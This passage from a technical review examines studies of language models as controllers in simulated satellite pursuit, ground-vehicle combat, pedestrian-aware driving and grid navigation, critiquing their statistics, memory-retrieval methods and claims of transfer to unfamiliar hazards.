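In a harder version of the game, the pursuer has to reach a target satellite while staying away from another satellite that guards it. Carrasco, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain*, tried text-only models with prompts written for a simple rendezvous, so the models' instructions hadn't prepared them for the guard. GPT's average closest approach to the target was 488 m, and LLaMA's was almost 2 km. Claude 3.5 did better, at 79 m from the target and 90 m from the guard.

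A fine-tuned LLaMA came within 13 m of the target on average but also within 12 m of the guard, as a pilot that ignored the guard might. Models that read screenshots of the game better balanced reaching the target with avoiding the guard. The LLaMA version averaged 18 m from the target and 291 m from the guard. These models also had new prompts and worked examples, so the improvement may not come from the images. The researchers say that language models beat most traditional methods in this game, but their figures for those methods come from the simpler pursuit game, which has no guard.

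The January 2026 final tested novelty more deliberately. The organiser introduced a third satellite the teams hadn't seen before, hoping to expose brittle software, and gave them three days to write a program for the final. According to Aerospace America's *Embry-Riddle Wins Annual Capture the Satellite Competition at AIAA SciTech Forum* (2026), the winning team used classical orbital mechanics, partly because its members thought AI would be risky and hard to explain. The joint team from MIT and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, which had entered the earlier language-model agents, came third, though the article doesn't describe its method. The result shows that a conventional controller can handle a new opponent when engineers have a few days to adapt it, so a frozen model would be most useful when they don't have that time.

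### Training and repeated practice

Some language-model planners that play against opponents were fine-tuned for the task. In *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) fine-tuned two models to command a team of ground vehicles, one to describe an overhead picture and the other to give orders. The commander won 83% of its battles against a rule-based enemy and 80% against a reinforcement-learning enemy. The same models won 67% and 71% without fine-tuning, and a rule-based commander won 58% and 72%.

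The untuned models were therefore competitive, but the experiments don't test unfamiliar opponents. The researchers increased the teams from five vehicles a side to seven and nine, but they used the same two enemy strategies throughout and didn't hold either out of training.

A language model can also write a controller instead of being one. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for both sides of a pursuit game called Car Tag. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn freely. In the basic version, GPT-4o writes a program for each side, the simulator runs the programs against each other 100 times from random starting positions, and the results go into the next prompt. This repeats until each side has 250 programs.

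The best pursuers matched or beat those written by people, and the best evaders matched a strong human design. Some of the top pursuers used tree search, which simulates many possible moves before choosing one. GPT-4o takes no part in the chase after writing the program, so the pursuer can respond as fast as its code runs.

This isn't zero-shot control, because the programs improve through thousands of simulated games. Dharna and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o was given its previous program but no results. It still produced strong pursuers, though weaker evaders, and they suggest that GPT-4o had already learned good pursuit methods from textbooks and public code. Even in this version, the system generated 250 programs per side, rejected any that failed basic tests and chose the best through a tournament, which a controller meeting a new opponent in the air could not do.

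Rehearsal takes more time and computation as the game becomes more complex. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar method for maritime capture-the-flag with three vehicles on each side. The search for programs used more than 30,000 calls to language models, and the best program won 68% of games against ten benchmark opponents. Each full round of benchmark games took about ten hours. The researchers kept changing the opponents during the search because programs developed against a fixed set overfitted to it, much as the four-legged robot's pursuit policies did when trained against too narrow a range of evaders.

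## Can a language model drive safely around unpredictable pedestrians?

Pedestrians can stop, hesitate or turn round halfway across the road, and a driver that assumes they will keep walking can hit them. In May 2026, Baimbetova and colleagues tested how frozen language models handle this behaviour in the simulated driving system described earlier, where the model reads a text description and picks one of five manoeuvres. In three of the four experiments, the model could also use a memory bank. The researchers planned 50 runs for each condition.

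### Rivals that had never met a pedestrian

In the first experiment, Gemma3-27B controlled the car without being given any examples. It got past a single crossing pedestrian without a collision in 68% of runs. Two reinforcement-learning policies managed 17.7% and 42.8%, but they had trained only among vehicles, whereas Gemma's training text almost certainly included a lot about people crossing roads. The comparison therefore shows only that a model with some knowledge of pedestrians did better than two policies with none.

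The competing controllers' failures include halts as well as collisions, so one of those controllers may have hit fewer pedestrians than Gemma. A smaller problem is that 17.7% and 42.8% must come from some number of runs other than fifty, since fifty runs can only produce multiples of 2%.

A large model may not have been necessary. In the second experiment, three models with between one and two billion weights succeeded without memory in 72% to 76% of runs with one pedestrian. Unless the two scenes differ in difficulty, something other than general knowledge is limiting the system's performance, perhaps the coarseness of the five manoeuvres.

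### Adding memories, then more pedestrians

In the second experiment, the small models also had a memory bank of successful moments from the same kind of crossing. The comparison this time was a reinforcement-learning policy that had trained with a single pedestrian. The third experiment used the same memory bank and policy but had three pedestrians on the road.

| Controller | One pedestrian, no memory | One pedestrian, with memory | Three pedestrians |
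|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 72% | 96% | 88% (with memory) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74% | 92% | 76% (with memory) |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 76% | 68% | 68% (with memory) |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 82% | – | 92% |

With memory, Gemma3-1B succeeded in 12 more of its 50 runs, too large a difference to put down to chance, and its average closest distance to the pedestrian grew from 2.6 m to 4.3 m. LLaMA3.2-1B succeeded in four fewer runs with memory. Baimbetova and colleagues suggest that conflicting examples made it hesitate, but a difference of four runs could easily be chance.

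With three pedestrians, the trained policy beat every language model, although it led Gemma3-1B by only two runs. The language model's advantage in the first experiment disappeared in this fairer comparison, where the policy had already encountered a pedestrian. The policy also did better with three pedestrians than with one, which may be chance, since the scene with three was supposed to be harder.

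Baimbetova and colleagues argue that the policy succeeded by leaving thin safety margins. Its smallest sideways distance to a pedestrian averaged 3 cm, compared with 1.5 m for Gemma3-1B. But sideways distance is a poor measure of danger here. If a car correctly stops 3 m short of a pedestrian and lets her walk across in front of it, the sideways distance still falls to zero as she passes.

The straight-line distance is more informative, and the controllers differed much less by that measure. The nearest approach averaged 2.6 m for the policy, 3.0 m for Gemma3-1B, 2.8 m for Qwen and 2.4 m for LLaMA, and varied by more than a metre between runs. The policy may have given way more often while Gemma steered round people.

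A shorter time to collision normally means the vehicle came closer to crashing, but the researchers also treat it as a sign of early reaction. Gemma3-1B's shortest time to collision averaged 0.35 seconds with memory, against 0.62 seconds for an agent without memory. If anything, these figures suggest the opposite of what the researchers conclude, but the results vary too much between runs to support either reading.

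### Old memories, new behaviour

The fourth experiment bears most directly on unseen hazards. The researchers filled the memory bank only with moments from pedestrians who turned back, then tested Gemma3-1B on other behaviour. It succeeded in 90% of runs with pedestrians crossing in both directions and 82% with hesitating pedestrians, compared with 94% with those who turned back. The car also passed closer to people in the two-way scene, coming within 2.9 m on average, compared with 3.8 m in the turn-back scene.

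Baimbetova and colleagues conclude that the memories carry general principles of interaction. The experiment can't show this, because they never ran Gemma3-1B without memory in the hesitation and two-way scenes. It might have scored the same 82% and 90% there unaided. Its 72% without memory comes from a different scene, so it can't serve as the baseline for these two. A memory bank of irrelevant moments would have been another useful control, since examples can help just by showing the model what a good answer looks like. They also didn't test the trained policy in this experiment.

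Hesitation may also be less novel than it sounds. The program compares moments by five numbers, which include the pedestrian's current speed but nothing about the previous few seconds. People have to stop before they turn round, at least in real life, so the memory bank may contain moments almost identical to those in which a hesitating pedestrian stands still.

### Exact inputs and quick answers

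The simulator gives the model exact positions and speeds, and nothing blocks the model's view. A child behind a parked van would appear in the prompt as clearly as one standing in the open. Baimbetova and colleagues acknowledge this and say the system still needs tests with realistic sensors.

Gemma3-1B took 0.118 seconds on average to make a decision and 1.26 seconds at worst, compared with about 0.0013 seconds for a reinforcement-learning policy. Its shortest recorded time was 0.00006 seconds, which is too short for any language model to write an answer. The software probably requests the next decision while the car is still carrying out the current one, so a reply is sometimes already waiting. If so, the average understates how long the model takes, and some decisions are based on an older view of the scene. Runs in the fourth experiment lasted about 3.2 seconds on average, so a delay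 of 1.26 seconds would take up more than a third of a typical run.

### What a failure rate of 10% to 30% means

Most of the language-model results in this study have failure rates between about 10% and 30%. Suppose every failure is a collision and each crossing carries the same independent risk. The chance of at least one collision in n crossings is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the risk per crossing. At 10%, the car is more likely than not to have hit somebody by the seventh crossing. At 30%, it takes only two crossings. Even the best result, a 4% failure rate, gives slightly more than an even chance of a collision within 17.

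These figures don't predict accidents in ordinary traffic, since the researchers designed the scenes to be difficult and some failures may be halts. But they rule out any claim that the controller is safe on its own. Even fifty runs without a failure would be too few to show that it is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of pedestrian in the test.

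The researchers also didn't compare the system with a simple emergency brake that stops the car whenever a collision is near. A brake like that might prevent many of the failures, or it might leave the language model with little to do.

### People who follow instructions

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, made pedestrians less predictable by having language models play them. They added people and vehicles with written instructions to scenes from real traffic recordings. The people could, for example, climb into vehicles, move traffic cones or direct traffic. In one set of tests, a frozen Qwen3.6-27B advised a simple rule-based driver every two seconds on changing lanes, honking and areas to avoid. The rule-based driver still set the speed.

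The overall score rose only from 0.353 to 0.389. When the model could also order stops, the penalty for entering forbidden areas fell from 0.561 to 0.146, but progress in those scenes fell from 0.600 to 0.395 and the overall score dropped to 0.309. The model could make the car more cautious but couldn't identify well enough when caution was necessary. Even the small gain to 0.389 may overstate the model's ability, because Qwen3.6-27B also controlled the people around the car, and a model may predict its own behaviour more easily. Like the pedestrian study, this test used information from the simulator, not cameras.

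### Driving from images

Language models that also accept images can use camera views of the road directly. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) put 15 of them, mostly general-purpose models, in control of a simulated car in 100 closed-loop scenes with pedestrians, obstacles and sudden braking. Each model received a front camera image, a view from above and directions, and returned low-level control signals. Gemma-3-27B, the same size of Gemma as in the first pedestrian experiment, had the highest average score, 12.6.

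The score multiplies route completion, safety and efficiency, so a car that earned half marks on all three would score only 12.5 if the scale runs to 100. Most models scored below 5. None of them was a leading model of late 2026, but the result fits the pattern that language models are better at choosing manoeuvres than at controlling the pedals.

Newer models can do more. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them at steering a real Toyota Corolla round a 127 m course of cones in a car park. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, and no other model got halfway. In eight of the 11 attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. A human driver had to brake in all ten failed attempts, although there were no pedestrians or sudden hazards. A model that misjudges where the lane is under these conditions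 isn't ready to make its own judgements about pedestrians.

### Rare hazards also defeat trained drivers

Many models trained specifically to drive also cope badly with rare hazards. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this with 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation, and the other changes one thing about it, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal or blocking the whole road with trucks. Across seven trained models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

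One of those models, SimLingo, builds on a vision-language model, but its success rate still fell from 79% to 55%. Another, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object and still often failed to stop for a completely blocked road, so better sensors alone would not have solved that problem. A rule-based driver with the same kind of exact information succeeded on 95% of the unfamiliar routes, but its designers had extended its rules to cover these hazards.

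Tests on real camera footage gave similar results. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models on recorded scenes, with pedestrians and stationary cars inserted directly in the path the car had driven. In the most favourable condition, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, the best model still planned an unsafe path 62% of the time. Each model made a single plan for a recorded scene, so it could not correct itself. Being able to do so may not help much, though. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) ran a closed-loop test of a different driving model, where the model could adjust its path as it drove, and found that front collisions rose from about one run in four to four in five when a stationary vehicle appeared ahead.

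Brief extra training on edited scenes taught one of the models in *ReactBench-AD* to brake, including for objects it hadn't seen. The original models may therefore have been limited more by a lack of emergency braking examples than by an inability to learn from them.

### Asking a general model for a way out

*AutoAgent0* (2026) combines the two approaches and tests the result in a closed loop on the *Fail2Drive* routes. A trained driver called SparseDriveV2 proposes paths, and a rule-based checker compares them with the map and the objects detected by the sensors. If no path passes, the system sends front-camera images and a description of the problem to Opus 5, a general model not adapted for driving. Opus 5 picks from up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. Ordinary code then works out the exact path, and the checker examines it. If the path fails, Opus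 5 receives an explanation of what was wrong and can try again, up to three attempts in total. If all three fail, the car brakes.

The researchers added these parts in stages. The table gives averages over all 200 routes, half of them unfamiliar.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Trained driver alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker, braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
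| With improved detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random manoeuvre instead of braking | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Manoeuvre chosen by Opus 5 | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Full system, with feedback from the checker | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system, given exact object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Checking, better detection and braking removed nearly 90% of the collisions without Opus 5 choosing any manoeuvres, although the detection stage can also consult Opus 5, which makes the model's total contribution hard to isolate. Letting Opus 5 choose manoeuvres then raised the success rate by up to nine points, but collisions almost tripled compared with braking. Its choices helped mainly by getting a stuck car moving again, rather than by protecting pedestrians.

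Opus 5's first choices had a success rate four points higher than random choices and led to about 40% fewer collisions. Letting the model revise a rejected plan helped more, raising success by about six points compared with asking again without feedback. On one route, Opus 5 failed to get past a blockage on the right, reversed to make room and then succeeded with the same manoeuvre. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, misread the movement of the vehicle blocking the road and crashed.

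The gains also depended on the kind of hazard. Better detection accounted for most of the improvement where the trained driver had missed pedestrians and animals. Opus 5 helped most on blocked roads, where the car needed to find a way round or wait.

Adding a language model isn't enough by itself to improve driving. The same study adapted an earlier system, AESOP, in which a language model chooses between continuing and stopping in a safe area. On 160 of the routes, the adapted version lowered the trained driver's success rate from 63.8% to 48.8%, partly because it intervened too often. The original system might do better than this adaptation in the conditions its designers intended.

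### Does the benefit survive imperfect sensors?

It can in this simulator, though detection errors make it less reliable. Even with sensed objects, the full *AutoAgent0* system succeeded 9.4 percentage points more often than the version that only braked. Giving it exact object positions cut its failures from 16.6% to 9.7% of runs, so faulty detection accounts for roughly two-fifths of them.

Opus 5 chose its manoeuvres from camera images, but the checker also used radar and laser measurements and an accurate map of the lanes. The researchers had also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and obstacles on a few thousand frames from the same simulator. The simulation paused while Opus 5 chose each manoeuvre, typically for four to five seconds, during which a real pedestrian would have kept walking.

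A second test used NavSafe-∞, a more realistic simulator, without the extra detectors. The full system raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%. In scenes based on crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, the rate rose from 43.3% to 50.0%, the smallest gain among the four kinds of scene.

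## Do retrieved examples help when the hazard is new?

A memory bank can give a frozen model experience that its instructions don't contain. Gemma3-1B drove much better with memories of the same kind of pedestrian crossing, but nobody tested it without memory when the pedestrians behaved differently. SAGE-LLM caught more targets with its stored knowledge, but its share of clean runs did not rise and may have fallen. The belief that memories carry over to new situations comes largely from three driving systems published in 2023 and 2024. A controlled experiment in October 2026 found that refilling the memory bank can erase gains like theirs.

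### The early case for memory

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 as a driver in HighwayEnv, a simple simulator that represents vehicles as rectangles seen from above. Once a second, the model received the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles as text and chose one of five manoeuvres. A run succeeded if the car drove for 30 seconds without a collision.

Each entry in DiLu's memory bank pairs a description of a scene with the reasoning and decision that suited it. Like SAGE-LLM, DiLu represents descriptions as lists of numbers to find the entries closest in meaning to the current scene. It puts those entries into the prompt before the current scene, presented as earlier questions that the model answered well. After a safe run, DiLu stores some of the decisions. If a run ends in a collision, GPT-4 looks for the mistake and writes a corrected answer, which DiLu stores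 instead.

The bank of examples started with five cases written by people. Without any examples, GPT-3.5 never completed the task, and its median run ended in less than five seconds. When the bank held 40 cases and each prompt included five of them, GPT-3.5 passed almost every test.

Wen and colleagues also moved the car to a wider road with denser traffic. In one comparison, DiLu's success rate fell from 70% to 35%, while a reinforcement-learning policy trained on the original road fell from 69% to about 10%. They describe ten test scenarios per setting, so rates like 35% and 69% are possible only if they ran some scenarios more than once. The number of examples in the prompt also mattered. With a bank of 20 cases and five examples, the median run fell from 30 seconds to 23 in the denser traffic. With three examples, it fell from 13 seconds to 5, hardly better than GPT-3.5 with no memory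 on the easier road.

Fu, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *LimSim++*, reported that success rose from 50% to 100% with only ten stored cases. But human experts had written those cases by correcting the model's mistakes in the preceding experiment. For example, GPT-3.5 had stopped far from a junction without traffic lights and waited until time ran out, but with memory it drove through. GPT-4 had already succeeded in 90% of runs on the same route without memory. Such corrections are useful for fixing known errors, but the experiment doesn't test whether they help with new hazards.

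*KoMA* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of transfer. GPT-4 drove two cars, one on a motorway and one on the ramp joining it, and the cars shared a memory bank. After each practice run, the software scored every decision for speed and time to collision, and a language model corrected the bad ones before they went into the bank. Over 40 practice runs, the success rate for merging rose from 30% to 70%. With a separate bank for each car, it reached only 45%, partly because a car that always started on the ramp gathered little experience of the motorway.

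Jiang and colleagues then tested the merging memories on roads that the bank didn't cover. The memories still helped when the motorway had one more or one fewer lane. At a roundabout, the car succeeded in 60% of runs without memory and 80% with it. If there were 20 runs of each, as in the merging tests, the 95% intervals are 39% to 78% and 58% to 92%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A roundabout is also fairly similar to a ramp, since at both the driver has to wait for a gap and join moving traffic.

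### Redrawing the memory bank

None of these studies separated the effect of memory from the effects of a lucky set of practice runs or a longer prompt. Jia and Li tried to do both in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* They kept the model, GPT-4o-mini, and its basic instructions fixed and varied the rest of the prompt. The main task was merging in HighwayEnv, with one decision a second. To fill a bank, the agent drove eight practice runs and stored cases and corrections from them. Jia and Li then froze the bank and tested every version from the same 100 starting positions.

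They tried two main kinds of retrieval. One was their reconstruction of DiLu. The other, their own design, stores a few seconds of driving as a graph of vehicles and lanes that tracks how the relations between them change, so it can match cases by movement as well as position.

With the first bank, memory seemed to help. The car avoided a collision in 51% of runs without memory, 67% with the DiLu reconstruction and 66% with the graph memory. In 24 runs, the car with graph memory avoided a crash that the car without memory had, and the reverse happened in 9. That imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance.

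Jia and Li repeated the test with nine more banks, each filled by eight fresh practice runs. The DiLu reconstruction now scored between 11% and 37%, and the graph memory between 8% and 48%. All of these results are below the 51% that the car achieved with no memory at all, so each kind of memory had helped with only one bank in ten. If a new bank were as likely to help as to harm, the probability of one success or none in ten would be

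(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1024,

or about 1.1%. Averaged over the ten banks, each memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 percentage points. The 95% intervals run from about −30 to −10 points, so the harm is clearer than its size.

More test runs with the first bank would not have revealed the problem. A hundred runs measure the effect of one bank quite accurately, but they don't show what effect another bank would have. The earlier driving studies, including the pedestrian study, each measured their gains with one bank or a handful.

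Collecting more experience made the results steadier but not better. With two banks of 40 practice runs each, the DiLu reconstruction scored 54% and 60%, compared with 67% and 28% for the corresponding small banks. Neither of the larger banks' scores differs clearly from the 51% without memory.

The researchers also tried replacing retrieval with a rulebook, which worked for some banks but not others. The model condensed each bank into at most eight rules, which then appeared in every prompt. With the first five banks, 97% or 98% of runs were free of collisions. Before testing five more, the researchers wrote down what result would show that the rulebook was not a solution. The new banks met that criterion, with 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23% of runs free of collisions.

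### Irrelevant text and a line of advice

Retrieval also makes the prompt longer. To measure the effect of length, Jia and Li replaced the retrieved examples with a fixed text that was irrelevant to the scene and gave no driving advice, making the prompts as long as the graph memory's. With this text, the car avoided collisions in 80% of runs, significantly more than with either memory, even when the memories used the first bank. Other irrelevant texts gave between 59% and 73%. Changing the irrelevant text therefore shifted the result by up to 21 points, more than the 15 or 16 points that memory had seemed to add.

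The irrelevant text probably helped by making the model brake earlier, which is a good policy in this merging task. The model chose to slow down in 33% of its first five decisions without additions to the prompt, and in 45% with the irrelevant text. It is much less clear why irrelevant text would make a model brake sooner, and the experiments only partly separate possible causes such as length, position and style. The effects also don't simply add up, since combining the DiLu reconstruction with irrelevant text lowered its score on three banks to between 26% and 30%.

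They then tried a single 15-token sentence telling the model to drive defensively and to prefer slowing down when uncertain. The collision-free rate rose to 98%, but the model chose to slow down in 99.9% of its decisions, whether or not the situation was uncertain. A script that always slows down, without a language model, also scored 98%.

### Caution mistaken for understanding

To avoid rewarding constant braking, Jia and Li added a second measure, which they call safe and swift. A run passes if the car avoids a collision, finishes in time and keeps an average speed of at least 90% of the average without memory. That average was 24.2 m/s, so the threshold is

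0.9 × 24.2 ≈ 21.8 m/s.

The table shows both measures, using the first bank for the memories.

| Added to the prompt | Collision-free | Safe and swift | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 40% | 24.2 m/s |
| DiLu reconstruction | 67% | 67% | 25.6 m/s |
| Graph memory | 66% | 45% | 23.2 m/s |
| The last few scenes | 75% | 31% | 22.5 m/s |
| Irrelevant text | 80% | 29% | 22.3 m/s |
| Rulebook | 97–98% | 0% | 21.0 m/s |

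The ranking almost reverses. The rulebook's score drops from the highest to zero because the car using it travels at 21.0 m/s, the same speed as the script that always slows down. The 15-token instruction produces almost the same driving, so it loses its lead for the same reason. The car given irrelevant text now scores lower than the car given no added text.

The zero depends partly on where the researchers set the threshold. At 85% instead of 90%, the threshold would be about 20.6 m/s, and a car averaging 21.0 m/s would mostly pass. But they fixed the rule in advance, and the broader point doesn't depend on the exact number, because the rulebook's best results came from driving more slowly everywhere. Across the ten banks, the share of early decisions to slow down predicted the rulebook's collision-free rate almost perfectly.

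The DiLu reconstruction does well on both measures with the first memory bank, but the other nine banks produced at most 37% collision-free runs. Since a run must be collision-free to count as safe and swift, none of those nine can have matched the 40% of safe and swift runs that the car achieved without memory.

Unneeded caution can easily be mistaken for transfer to new hazards. A bank of examples that makes the model brake more will reduce collisions with hesitating pedestrians, fallen cargo and anything else for which braking is the right response, even if the model has learned nothing about them. The model will then do badly when the safe response is to keep moving, such as when clearing a railway crossing. This objection applies less to KoMA than to most studies, because a car that failed to leave the roundabout in time counted as a failure, but Jiang and colleagues did not test irrelevant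 text as a comparison.

### A hard stop with a warning

To test selective caution, Jia and Li built a scene in which the car follows another vehicle. In half the runs, the vehicle ahead taps its brakes at the fourth and sixth decisions, then brakes hard just after the eighth. In the other half, it drives normally. They adjusted the positions so that, immediately before the hard stop, a description of the current moment looks the same in both cases, and only the earlier taps indicate the danger. A run succeeds if the car avoids a collision and travels further than it would by braking constantly.

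A scripted driver that knew which kind of vehicle it was following succeeded every time, so the task is possible. None of the language-model designs succeeded in any of its 20 dangerous runs with either of the two example banks.

The DiLu reconstruction failed differently with each bank. With one, it crashed in every dangerous run but drove perfectly behind the harmless vehicle. With the other, it never crashed but ran out of time in every run, dangerous or harmless. Swapping eight practice runs for eight others made its driving timid instead of reckless, but it didn't learn what the taps meant from either bank.

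Better retrieval alone would probably not have solved this. In another version, the model had no memory bank but received its last few observations directly, including both taps. It survived all 20 hard stops but moved too slowly to reach the distance target in any of them, and it reached the target in only 9 of the 20 harmless runs. It had the evidence it needed but responded with general caution. The memory banks also came from practice runs on this same test, so a hard stop was not a new hazard.

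Memory had its best result in an earlier test, where the vehicle ahead repeatedly stopped and started. The DiLu reconstruction succeeded in 95% of 20 runs, compared with 45% without memory. The success rate was 80% with a second memory bank but 10% with a third. The reconstruction's success rate was 5% when the vehicle ahead changed speed faster and zero when the gap to it was larger. These two changes are small compared with what people usually mean by a new hazard, though they may have made the task harder for any driver.

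### How far the result reaches

The effect of memory also depended on how often the model made decisions. With the DiLu reconstruction, it was +40 percentage points at one decision every two seconds, +16 at one a second and −30 at three a second. The slowest and fastest conditions had only 20 runs each, so the sizes are uncertain, but a 70-point difference is hard to dismiss. Jiang and colleagues reported KoMA's gains at two decisions a second, with a stronger model and a different memory design, so the rate at which memory becomes harmful probably differs between systems. A memory that works in a slow simulation may need retesting on a machine that has to decide faster.

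The biggest limitation is that all the decisive comparisons used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. When Jia and Li ran the merging task with Llama-3.3-70B, every version avoided collisions in at least 90% of runs, so memory had little room to help. Without memory, Llama also passed all 20 runs behind the vehicle that stopped and started. Adding the graph memory lowered its pass rate to 60%, and adding irrelevant text also did harm. Memory can therefore hurt a more capable model, but these tests were too easy to show whether it could help such a model with harder hazards.

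HighwayEnv also gives the model exact positions and a short list of manoeuvres. The researchers did recreate the starting conditions of dangerous lane changes recorded on German motorways, but no version with a memory beat the 87.5% collision-free rate of the version without one. Each version had only 40 runs in that test, and the traffic was simulated after the first moment.

The researchers tested a reconstruction of DiLu, so their result doesn't refute the original, which used GPT-3.5, began with cases written by people and drove on a different road. An earlier version of the reconstruction had a fault that made it score 37.5% with the first bank instead of 67%, which would have made the researchers' own graph memory look far superior. They found the fault by checking their code against the original method, and they published the correction even though it removed their design's advantage.

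The most important limit for unseen hazards is that the stored cases and the test cases nearly always came from the same task. Jia and Li show that retrieval can fail even when the stored cases are relevant, but they don't measure how well stored cases of merging would help with, say, an overturned lorry.

### Training a model to use its memories

Frozen models may use memories badly because they weren't trained to use them. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned small models with retrieved cases already in the prompt, so the models could learn what to take from them. The tasks were household chores and school science experiments in text-based simulations. The researchers trained the models on some types of task and tested them on others, so a model might learn to clean objects and then have to heat one.

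This is further training, but the weights don't change when the models meet the new tasks. The table shows how often one model, Ministral 3-8B, succeeded at types of household task absent from its fine-tuning, depending on what the memory bank contained.

| Model | Many runs of the new task types | Five runs of each new type | Only other task types | Empty bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 44% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
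| Fine-tuned without retrieved cases | 68% | 51% | 30% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned with retrieved cases | 92% | 84% | 42% | 31% |

Training with retrieved cases helped a lot when the bank covered the new tasks, and five examples of each type worked nearly as well as hundreds. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning in the three other models tested on household tasks, and in three of the four models on science tasks.

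The last two columns are closer to the case of a car facing an unrecorded hazard. When the bank held only other types of task, the specially trained model succeeded in 42% of runs, 11 points more than with an empty bank. On the science tasks, the corresponding figures were 9% and 3%, compared with 48% when the bank covered the new types. Most of the headline gain therefore applies to types of task that the model was not trained on but that the bank covers.

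That could still be useful for a fleet of vehicles. If one car meets a strange hazard, engineers could add a handful of good responses to a shared bank much faster than they could retrain every car. Ferraz and colleagues found that records of failed attempts can also help. When the specially trained model retried a household task with its failed attempt in memory, it succeeded in 61% of runs, about twice its rate with an empty bank. The same procedure didn't help on the science tasks. Other cars could use the record of a crash, even though the crashed car can't try again.

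### When a stored case misleads

Retrieval finds cases with similar descriptions, and the safe action can depend on something the description leaves out. Suppose a bank contains a car that was travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road and began braking 50 m from a stationary lorry. With braking of 6.5 m/s², it needed

v²/(2a) = 20²/13 ≈ 31 m,

so the case went into the bank as a success. On ice, where the same car might manage only 1.5 m/s², it would need about 133 m. If the prompt lists only positions and speeds, the two scenes look identical at 50 m, and the retrieved case recommends waiting until it's too late.

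Models tend to copy the examples they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a retrieved case resembled the current one, the more closely the model's output resembled the stored output. They saw this in a driving agent, a medical-records agent and an agent that detects network attacks. Copying helps if the stored answer is right for the new case, but does harm if that answer was wrong or depended on different conditions.

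A bank that grows while the machine runs can also fill up with errors. The driving agent, which used GPT-4o-mini, predicted a car's path for the next three seconds in 2,000 recorded scenes. A prediction succeeded if it stayed close to the path the human driver took. With a fixed bank of 180 human examples, the agent succeeded 41% of the time. When it also stored all its own answers, its success rate fell to 32%. When it stored only the answers that matched the human path well, the rate rose to 51%, and this filter kept working when the kind of scene changed partway through.

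But that filter needs the right answer, which nobody has when a hazard is new. When a language model judged which answers to keep, the success rate was 37%, lower than with the fixed bank. DiLu and KoMA also rely on a language model to correct their stored decisions. A controller is most likely to be wrong on its first attempts at an unfamiliar hazard, and it may misjudge those attempts for the same reason.

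Condensing cases into general rules carries a similar risk, because a rule can omit the conditions under which it worked. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared banks of complete runs with banks of rules and summaries, using three models on household, shopping and science tasks. Complete runs did better in seven of the nine comparisons, and the other two were nearly level. A bad rule can also return after it is deleted, because the model may have already acted on it and stored the resulting run, from which it can later derive the same rule.

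Their alternative keeps the complete runs and has the model write fresh advice for each task, which the software then discards. Compared with seven other methods, including one without memory, it had the highest success rate in seven of nine settings. Writing fresh advice lets the model consider whether an old case fits the present one. In the icy road example, this would help only if the prompt mentioned the ice.

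## Can a language model act in worlds with unfamiliar layouts and rules?

When a road turns to ice and the controller has no stored case for ice, it has to work out how the car now behaves by acting and observing the results. Researchers mostly study this ability with grid puzzles and video games, where they can change a layout or a rule and keep everything else the same.

A model may score low in such a test because it misreads the scene, loses track of where things are, fails to work out a rule or plans too few steps ahead. Comparing tests that give the model different amounts of information helps to separate these causes. For instance, if a model receives an exact map and all the rules, neither its sensors nor a hidden rule can explain a low score.

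### Finding a way across a grid

In *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?*, Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023) gave GPT-4 a written list of the obstacles on a six-by-six grid and asked it to write the moves that led to a goal. With five to 15 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 succeeded in about half of the tasks. The success rate rose to 76% when the examples also tracked the position after every move, and to 79% when they included reasoning about the directions of the goal and the obstacles.

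The biggest improvement came from feedback. GPT-4 succeeded in 96% of tasks when it could carry out part of a plan, receive a warning one step before an obstacle, and plan again. It was good at choosing the next few moves but poor at planning a whole route in advance. This weakness matters less for a closed-loop controller, which can also replan. But GPT-4 was warned about obstacles, while a controller near an unseen hazard would have to detect the danger itself.

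Aghzal and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on grids of the same size with up to five obstacles. The best of them, T5-base, solved 98% of new, similar tasks but only 55% on seven-by-seven grids. On grids of the original size with six to 11 obstacles, it still solved 86%, while another model, BART-base, fell from 81% to 30%. GPT-4 with feedback solved 98% on the larger grids and 83% on the crowded ones. So even in 2023, a prompted general model handled larger grids better than models trained on one size.

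### Arcade games drawn in text

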